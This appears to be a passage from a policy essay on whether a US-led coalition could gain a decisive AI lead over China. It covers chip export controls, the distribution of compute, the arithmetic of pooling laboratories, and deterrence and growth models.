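On the day of the signing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, released a rule on remote access to AI chips. Reports give different dates for it because it came out in stages. BIS (2026) announced it on November 15 and filed it for public inspection on November 16. The rule was published on November 19 and took effect the same day, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

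The rule addresses a gap in the older controls. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in a data centre abroad. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or 18 other places, including foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of them. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in American export rules, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Belfield estimated that a frontier training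 run around 2030 would use tens of millions of chips, so a Chinese developer could do very little frontier work below the limit.

Data centres that share workloads count as one, so operators cannot get around the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre that starts giving Chinese customers this much computing power must get a licence, even if it bought its chips for another purpose, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

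The rule also affects members of the coalition. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions. BIS cited the risk that someone would divert the chips. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the day BIS announced the rule. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which has long included Qatar and the Emirates. Three of the ten countries that had just declared themselves "aligned partners" now need Washington's permission for the most important hardware in the supply chain, though Washington may approve most applications.

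The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS described it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The law firm also points out that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act without one. A data-centre company challenging the rule could cite that request.

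Whether these controls amount to a coalition depends mainly on who decided them. When the Biden administration restricted chipmaking machines, it worked with the two allies whose companies build them. The remote-access rule, by contrast, is an American law that foreign data centres must follow, and the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. It is a denial policy, perhaps a strong one, but the allies do not help make it.

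### Who is missing

| Country | What it brings | Position in Pax Silica | Signed in San Francisco on November 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea | Chip manufacturing | Founders | Yes |
| Singapore | Regional base for American technology firms | Founder | Yes |
| Qatar, UAE | Energy and state investment funds | Joined January 2026 | Yes |
| India | Engineers and some mineral processing | Joined February 2026 | Yes |
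| Netherlands | ASML's chipmaking machines | Joined June 2026 | No |
| Taiwan | TSMC's chip factories | Partner that has not signed | No |
| Kazakhstan | Critical minerals | Joined June 2026, also in China's organization | No |
| Canada | Technical talent and sites for data centres | Observer | No |

The Netherlands and Taiwan are the most important absences, because their companies control two of the narrowest chokepoints in the chip industry. Taiwan may be absent mainly for diplomatic reasons, since none of the ten signatories recognises it as a state. Bean still counts Taiwan alongside the members of Pax Silica.

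Taiwan's absence also matters less than it seems because TSMC must follow American export rules whether or not Taiwan signs a declaration. The United States claims authority over many foreign chips made with American technology, and in November BIS kept the rules that apply this claim to advanced computing chips worldwide.

Dutch reluctance is more of a problem. Congress is moving toward a similar approach with the MATCH Act, one of the two bills that Amodei praised in June. It would further restrict ASML's sales of older lithography machines to Chinese customers and its servicing of machines already sold to them. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose the bill, according to *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology site IO+. If Congress passes it, Washington will be pressuring the Netherlands, the partner whose cooperation it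 most needs, over export controls that a shared denial policy should settle by agreement.

It is also hard to call the group of ten a coalition of democracies. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies without competitive national elections, and they belong to the inner group while the Netherlands, Germany and Canada do not. The *Pax Silica Declaration* asks for partners "committed to fair market practices" and does not mention democracy, elections or human rights. Amodei wanted members to reject AI-powered repression, but a government could sign this declaration without giving up any surveillance.

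"Allied" is also a loose description, because only Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia have mutual defence treaties with the United States. India has avoided formal alliances since independence.

The Atlantic Council thinks the members were chosen for what they could contribute, and describes the approach as more transactional than the Biden administration's. The Gulf monarchies are sensible choices on that basis, because they can supply the electricity and money that large data centres need. But a partner that joined for business reasons may also do business with the other side. The Carnegie Endowment noted in March that the Emirates was increasingly working with China to develop its AI capacity. If the coalition's strength depends partly on data centres in the Gulf, a change of policy in Abu Dhabi could move computing power from one side to the other. In the table of alliances at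 the start, the Emirates is a B that has not finally chosen between A and D.

### Is anyone building AI together?

These governments have published no commitment to train a model together, share model weights or run a common data centre. The American companies that build the leading models still compete with each other, and partner governments have no formal say in what those companies develop. Partners cannot even be sure of using the models, since the June suspension of Anthropic's foreign users also covered allied countries. In November BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's special export category for model weights. This might make it easier to share weights with allies later, but nobody has announced a plan to do so.

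A secret agreement is possible, as the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Aschenbrenner takes as his model, was secret. Two governments could quietly share classified AI work or reserve some computing power for each other's armed forces. A merged project on the scale Aschenbrenner imagined would be harder to hide because it would need enormous data centres and the researchers of several well-known companies.

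The clearest examples of pooled computing are in Europe and do not include the United States. Since 2018 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking has combined money from the European Union and its member states to buy supercomputers that researchers and companies across the continent can use. These machines serve many separate projects, and no government has used them to build a common frontier model.

A more ambitious effort began on December 3, 2026, when eight large companies, including ASML, Airbus and Siemens, launched the Tech Creators Coalition at a summit in Paris. The French president and the Dutch prime minister had initiated it. As part of the plans, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral are building computing capacity together in Europe to train AI models. ASML has invested €1.7 billion in Mistral since 2025 and holds about 11 percent of it.

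The sums are small compared with what the proposals for an allied project require. According to IO+, the thirty projects presented in Paris are together worth a little more than €3 billion, which is at most one or two percent of what Belfield estimates a single frontier training run would cost around 2030. The partners are companies, so a Dutch or French minister would not necessarily control what they build.

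For now, the money matters less than the companies' motive, which is to make Europe less dependent on both the United States and China. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that both countries had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. The Commission had itself joined Pax Silica in June. The Paris plans are a modest version of the separate projects that Belfield expected from worried allies, and they come from members of the American coalition.

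## How much faster could a pooled project go?

Merging laboratories would put more chips behind one training run, so a coalition would reach the next level of AI sooner. Rough arithmetic suggests that merging the five largest American developers might gain about nine months if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, and more if that growth slows. At the fivefold rate, adding every chip in the rest of the world outside China would gain less than two months. Allies have few AI chips to add, but their companies make machines, processors and memory that every developer needs, and they can refuse to sell these to China.

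### Where the chips are

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The other 18 percent or so went to the rest of the world, including countries such as Malaysia that are not American allies. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes similar proportions in 2031, with about 15 percent for China, 5 percent for Europe and 11 percent for other countries outside the United States.

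The American advantage is larger if we count by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power at about 16 times China's.

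To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same speed on paper. Its middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute in the country. The true figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. This estimate does not count the computing power that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, as Epoch AI notes. Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how much they rent, because the providers do not publish it, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

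These figures imply that China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic probably had more than one million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The labs inside Google and Meta together used about 2.4 million, perhaps 15 percent of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. Epoch's estimates for the five developers, which it calls tentative, total a little under six million.

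### What a larger run gains

The compute behind the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. If it grows *g*-fold each year, the largest run in *t* years will use *g*ᵗ times as much compute as today's largest. A project that pools its chips can do a run *m* times larger now. Without pooling, that run would have to wait until *g*ᵗ = *m*, so the time gained is

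*t* = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

With *g* = 5, a run three times larger arrives about 8 months early (1.10 / 1.61 = 0.68 years). A run ten times larger arrives about 17 months early. Each further tripling adds only another 8 months.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together have about twice as many chips as OpenAI alone, and all five developers have about 3.4 times as many. Ten times OpenAI's total would be 17 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had in operation. A merged project could therefore train a model with ten times OpenAI's compute only by also using a larger share of its chips for one run. That would leave fewer chips for serving customers and running experiments, so the project would have to give up some revenue and research.

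| What the project pools | Increase in compute (*m*) | Months gained if runs grow 5× a year | 4× a year | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All American chips plus all others outside China | 1.25 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| All five large American developers | 3.4 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| Tenfold increase | 10 | 17 | 20 | 30 |

The first row shows that allied chips would add little even if every country outside China handed over all the chips it has, some of which American companies already own. The other rows compare the pool with OpenAI alone. The last column uses the growth rate of the computing power sold worldwide each quarter, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. OpenAI has grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which it cannot do forever. If growth in the largest runs slows to the worldwide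 rate, a pooled project's head start will last more months, because separate laboratories will need longer to reach the same size.

The calculation assumes that progress comes only from compute. But AI also improves because researchers find better algorithms, and a larger run does not make them find those sooner. Suppose that better algorithms triple what developers can do with the same chips each year. If compute also grew fivefold a year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold, and a run three times larger would gain about 5 months instead of 8.

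It also assumes that the gain comes only once. After the merger the project would grow at the same rate as before, so it would stay eight months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Growth might even slow. The five developers already use more than a third of the world's AI chips, and a merged project that took the rest would have to wait for factories to make more. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold annual growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

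Finally, the project has to be able to use the chips together. During training, chips constantly exchange results. In one of Nvidia's current racks, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only 100 to chips outside the rack, according to Epoch AI. Links between distant data centres are slower still. The largest single site, xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has somewhat more than a million H100-equivalents, so a run using all six million would have to be spread over many sites. The chips also differ. Google designs its own, Anthropic uses many of Amazon's, and OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia's, so engineers would have to adapt the training program to each.

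Companies can also pool chips without a merger. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. If competing laboratories already do this, a government project would add less than the table suggests.

### How far behind China is

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then one of China's best models, about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, with older American models. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. On hacking tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February.

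A week later Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) in rankings from the evaluator Arena. Government testers found it well behind in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

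One model can therefore be level with the frontier in one skill and well behind in another. Kimi K3 was good at building web pages, but that skill matters less for a military lead than breaking into networks. AISI had earlier put the gap for open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By November 2026 the gap may have been widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could grow to nine as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. The article appeared eight days after the American rule on remote access took effect. That was too soon for the rule to have affected finished models, although data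 centres may have turned away Chinese customers in advance.

All of these comparisons use released models. American and Chinese laboratories may both have better ones that they have not released.

China is closer to the United States than its computing power would suggest. With a seven-to-one American advantage and fivefold annual growth, the formula puts China about 15 months behind, or about nine after allowing for better algorithms, as before. These figures are rough, since the United States divides its chips among several laboratories, but both are longer than the six or seven months in most recent estimates.

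ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes the difference to "drafting", a term from cycling, where riders save energy by staying close behind a leader. Chinese laboratories train on American models' answers, use techniques that American laboratories have already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. The newsletter estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting, which shortens the gap by about seven months.

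This weakens the case for merging, because China could copy part of whatever the merged project gained. Preventing the copying would add almost as much to the lead as merging the five developers, and separate companies could prevent some of it with better security and tighter control of who can query their models. Aschenbrenner would reply that only a government project could protect its secrets well enough. He may be right about stolen weights, but a merged laboratory that sold its models to the public would still have to stop competitors from training on the models' outputs.

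### The chokepoints that allies control

Allies can also lengthen the lead by slowing China's progress. How long that works depends on how quickly China can replace what each ally supplies.

| Step | Who controls it | How far China has got |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography, which prints the circuits | Netherlands (ASML) | Unlikely to have advanced machines of its own until after 2030 |
| Fabrication, which turns silicon into processors | Taiwan (TSMC) | Half of TSMC's transistor density in mass production |
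| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung) and the United States (Micron) | Two generations behind, but increasing output quickly |
| Materials | Japan for many specialised chemicals, China for rare earths and gallium | Already the main supplier of several |

Lithography is probably the hardest step for China to replace. Without ASML's most advanced machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC prints fine circuits with older equipment by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at roughly 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC moves on to 1.4 nanometres, which fits more transistors on a chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes SMIC's lag directly to American and allied controls on equipment.

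SMIC can still make more of the chips it already knows how to make. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC's advanced factories would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. But SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC.

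High-bandwidth memory is China's most urgent shortage and the one it is fixing fastest. Before the United States restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign units, which Epoch AI expects them to use up in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is replacing the foreign supply. It was devoting about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia would then have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times in 2026.

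But better memory supply would not close the gap in processors. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will probably make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million, about 25 times as much. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch roughly estimates that even if China increases its memory production about eighteenfold by 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most a fifth of what Nvidia will make in 2028.

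Other Chinese designers would add to this. Cambricon, for example, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but it needs the same SMIC wafers and scarce memory as Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

These comparisons measure processing speed, and Huawei does better by other measures. Its chips move data almost as fast for their price as Nvidia's, and its newest design links 8,192 of them into one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But its software is poor. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is 7 percent of Colossus 2's total.

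China has chokepoints of its own. A coalition that cuts off lithography machines may lose access to rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many other components. But China still has more to lose from such an exchange, at least over chips, because Epoch estimates that its economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption of chip supplies as America's.

### Selling chips to the rival

The United States has not always used these chokepoints. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to meet earlier limits, and in July it allowed them again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to China's shipments of key materials, according to SemiAnalysis. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

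If Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the sale would roughly double the total of China's compute at the end of 2025 and what Huawei will make in 2026. By the formula, doubling compute is worth about five months, which is most of the current gap.

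Supporters of these sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, disputes this in its case against selling the B30A, a reduced version of a newer Nvidia chip. Huawei cannot make enough chips, so losing some buyers would hardly slow its growth. Beijing can also keep demand for Chinese chips high by restricting American ones in critical infrastructure.

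Few of the chips seem to have reached China. Tom's Hardware's article on Huawei put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero in 2026. But a policy that Washington can reverse twice in four months is a weak basis for a coalition. The Netherlands and South Korea would have little reason to turn down Chinese orders for equipment and memory if the United States were selling China finished chips.

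### Would merging slow the work down?

The argument so far assumes that merged laboratories would work as well as separate ones. Critics of merging doubt this, and some think the project would be slower than the best company working alone.

Their main concern is management. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failing training run. Competition lets the best-run laboratory pull ahead, while a single project depends on the managers it is given, whom a government might choose for political reasons. By the formula, even a tenfold increase in compute gains only 17 months, and a badly run organisation could lose that much time.

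The Manhattan Project, which supporters of pooling often cite, took only about three years, but it shows the value of starting a large project rather than of merging existing ones. Before it began, the West had put very little money or organised work into the bomb, whereas AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Nuclear fusion may be a closer comparison. Researchers tried many reactor designs in the 1960s. Governments later concentrated their money on one, the tokamak, which holds hot gas in a ring-shaped magnetic field, and progress slowed. Some critics blame the concentration of funding, which may have stopped researchers from finding better designs. Others think fusion was too hard before better magnets and materials existed, and that governments merged their efforts because each attempt had become expensive. A merged AI project could have the same problem if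 it bet on one method when a rival laboratory would have found a better one.

A pooled project might also lose staff. Kannegieter (2024) warned in *AI Timelines and National Security* that nationalising laboratories and limiting the participation of foreign researchers could stifle the innovation and collaboration that AI needs. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours. The strict vetting that Aschenbrenner wants might exclude many of those who now work in American laboratories. Others might refuse to work on a military project, and some could go home and help the rival.

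Suppose merging all five developers gains nine months. If the project then works 20 percent more slowly than the companies would have, it loses 2.4 months a year and uses up the gain in a little under four years. At half speed, the gain lasts 18 months. Reorganising would also take time at the start, as teams move to secure sites and agree on whose methods to use. Six months of disruption would use up two-thirds of the gain before the first joint run began.

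Nobody has measured how much a merger would slow research. In a 2024 Forethought note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson list bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the factors that could slow a merged project, but they leave the net effect open. I expect timing to matter a great deal. A merger shortly before a decisive training run could gain several months, while one made years earlier would give these problems time to build up.

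The project might avoid some of the loss by pooling only the most expensive step. It could train one very large model, test it for dangerous abilities, and then let five or more companies adapt it and sell products based on it. This would keep most of the gain from pooling chips while preserving competition in the later work. The coalition would still have only one attempt at the largest training run, and if the project chose the wrong method, no other Western laboratory would have enough chips to try a different one.

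## When would a lead over China amount to unipolarity?

Pooling Western AI development might extend today's lead over China from six or seven months to about a year. The coalition would be the world's only pole if a year were long enough to turn better AI into power that China could neither resist nor match. If China caught up sooner, there would still be two poles. The outcome depends on the speed of the takeoff and on how long armies and factories take to put better AI to use.

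In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the holder gets its way in every area of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. A coalition of democracies might meet only Bostrom's definition. It could have a year in which it was able to disarm China, choose not to, and lose the chance when China caught up. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

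Scholars of international relations call a world with no authority above states anarchy, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy. Ordinary unipolarity requires much less. The United States had no equal in the 1990s, yet India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 against its wishes. A coalition could be the only pole without governing China, but it would have to be able to overrule Beijing on the questions it cares about most, such as whether China may build a superintelligence of its own.

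### Could better AI defeat a nuclear power?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years could be enough to win a war outright. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided bombs, better sensors and early stealth aircraft. He expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

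At that rate, a 12-month lead would equal a little more than ten years of ordinary progress, or a third to a half of the American lead over Iraq. The coalition would need a lead of two or three years to match the American one. Aschenbrenner also allows for a faster intelligence explosion in which a lead of a few months would be enough, because the first superintelligent systems might shut down an older military by hacking it before anyone had built new weapons.

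But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. To overrule China by force, a coalition would have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal or be able to shoot down its missiles. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both, with better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage the weapons, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

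Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure, because nuclear weapons are simple. A warhead does not need a computer, and missiles can run on 1950s technology. The weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. Submarines hide in a vast ocean, and physics limits how much anyone can learn from engine noise that has travelled through churning water. Most of these examples come from the American arsenal, though. China has fewer warheads and missile submarines, so its forces might be easier to find.

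A threatened government could also make its arsenal harder to disable. It could let more people order a launch, in case drones killed its leaders, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. It could also hide a large stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there. The detonation might cause a nuclear winter, and missile defence would be useless against it. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because they make an accidental or rogue launch more likely. But none requires advanced AI, so a country that had lost the race could still adopt them.

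All of these measures protect a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani call it the cornerstone of deterrence and point out that the United States is 15 times wealthier than Russia and still cannot dictate to it. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them, adds in her summary that nobody can test a first strike on the real target. An attacker would have to be almost perfect at the first attempt, because destroying 99 percent of 500 warheads would still leave five.

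The best argument on Aschenbrenner's side is that AI could let the United States field an attack before China fields its defence, even if it cannot overcome the physics of the ocean. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, points out that nuclear states have always had time to update their forces when a rival invented something new. Its hypothetical example is a United States with a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. Automated military research could open gaps like that repeatedly. But the attacker would have to build millions of drones and get them into position, while the defender might only have to hide a few bombs.

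If deterrence holds, a lead would still change a great deal outside China. Nuclear threats are credible when a country defends its own territory, but much less so in disputes elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib expect a superpower with better AI to win proxy wars and to start more of them. China might then lose a contest over the South China Sea but remain safe at home, leaving a lopsided bipolar world. Even these victories would depend on how much the coalition was willing to sacrifice. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Afghanistan, but it left in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power.

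Armed forces also take time to adopt new technology. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it rather unlikely that anyone will quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. In their view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. China already makes most of the world's small drones, so it could be a year behind in AI and still have more drones.

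### Could the allies outgrow everyone else?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a route to dominance that involves no attack. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so a country that is eight times larger than another stays eight times larger if both grow at the same rate. AGI and capable robots might change this. A country could spend its output on more artificial workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

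*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is the number of years and *k* is the same constant for everyone. At any moment the growth rate equals *k* times current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose a coalition starts with 60 units of output, everyone else together has 40, and *k* is 0.001. The coalition then begins by growing 6 percent a year and the others 4 percent.

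| Year | Coalition's output | Everyone else's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 6 |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 13.5 |

In this example, both sides get AGI on the same day, and the coalition pulls ahead because it is larger. The equation cannot hold forever, since it gives the coalition infinite output before the end of year 17. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

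If growth did accelerate like this, a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter, and the other countries could trade with each other and grow faster. But the United States and its allies together already have more than half. A bloc that large could also insist on terms that still let it pull ahead, because other countries would want to keep trading with it.

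The more serious obstacle is diffusion, the spread of technology to countries that did not invent it. Followers can copy in a few years what took the leader decades to develop. Forethought expects American AI companies to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories are. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which Germany would then have. A coalition that included Germany would lose nothing by this, which is one reason a bloc has better prospects than the United States alone. But German companies also sell to China, and the coalition would have to stop them from passing on the most valuable products.

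Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined effort to block diffusion. It thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* is more confident because spying and copying happen at a human pace, which might be too slow during an intelligence explosion. The commenter thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough, and one of months might be, if nobody attacked the leader or cut off its trade.

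Past leads have not lasted. A companion article to RAND's work on this question, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, mentions Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, both of which rivals eroded. The report itself, by Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks what would have to be different about AGI. He models a leader and a follower, and tracks the gap in the quality of their AI (*x*) and in how widely they use it (*z*). Once the initial head start has faded, and if there is enough hardware, the gaps change as follows:

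change in *x* = −*cx* + *βz*

change in *z* = −*dz* + *ρx*

Here *c* and *d* measure how fast each gap would close on its own, for example because the follower copies the leader. *β* measures how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and *ρ* measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. When *c* and *d* are positive, the gaps close if *cd* is larger than *βρ*. In one of Sytsma's examples, *c* and *d* are both 0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1, so *cd* is 0.0625, *βρ* is 0.005 and the gaps close. In another, *c* and *d* are both 0.2 and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, so the gap widens by itself. If AI improves itself, *c* becomes negative and the gap grows whatever the other values are.

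Sytsma ran the full model, which also includes hardware and investment, 4,000 times with different parameter values. With a 12-month head start, the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 57 percent of runs if investment moved quickly, and in 46 percent if it moved slowly. In about a fifth of the runs, the gap was on course to close. A three-month head start produced the hundredfold gap in 46 percent of runs with fast-moving investment and 39 percent with slow-moving investment, so the length of the lead mattered less than the forces that widened or narrowed it afterwards.

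These percentages depend heavily on Sytsma's assumptions. He drew −*c* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI improved itself in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs account for 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. By rough calculation, nearly four in five runs with self-improving AI produced such a gap, compared with about one in twenty without it. The model is therefore better evidence of how much the odds of dominance depend on an intelligence explosion than of the odds themselves.

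The hundredfold gap also took about ten years to appear in the runs with self-improving AI, so the follower would have time to respond. Sytsma tested a follower that waits until the leader is five times richer, then tries to cut off the leader's hardware and slow its research. The strongest version of this response prevented the hundredfold gap in 12 percent of cases with self-improvement and 93 percent of cases without it. Even enormous wealth would not guarantee that the leader could overrule the follower. North Korea's economy is far less than a hundredth the size of America's, yet the United States has not been able to take away North Korea's nuclear weapons.

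### The same lead in three takeoffs

Suppose the coalition builds human-level AI 12 months before China. The table compares takeoffs in which superintelligence follows six months, three years or ten years later. The last column assumes that China is short of chips and advances at half the coalition's speed.

| Length of takeoff | Where China is when the coalition reaches superintelligence, at equal speed | Coalition's lead to superintelligence, at equal speed | Coalition's lead if China moves at half speed |
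|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months short of human-level AI | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 years | Two-thirds of the way from human-level AI | 12 months | 4 years |
| 10 years | Nine-tenths of the way from human-level AI | 12 months | 11 years |

In the six-month takeoff, the coalition would have superintelligence for half a year before China had even human-level AI. The coalition's AI would be far more capable than China's, but there would be little time to build anything with it. Forethought estimates that the number of factories and robots would take about a year to double just after AGI, though it now thinks the doubling might be faster after a software-driven intelligence explosion. At the one-year rate, the coalition could only double its industrial capacity before China reached superintelligence too. It would have to rely on hacking and on whatever it could get into Chinese territory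 to disable data centres or warheads.

Beijing would probably act before the coalition became a single pole. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance, and *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that some governments would risk nuclear war to prevent such a bid. A 12-month lead could create a single pole if AI takeoff took only months, but whether it did would depend on the coalition's access to China and on whether China's nuclear forces survived.

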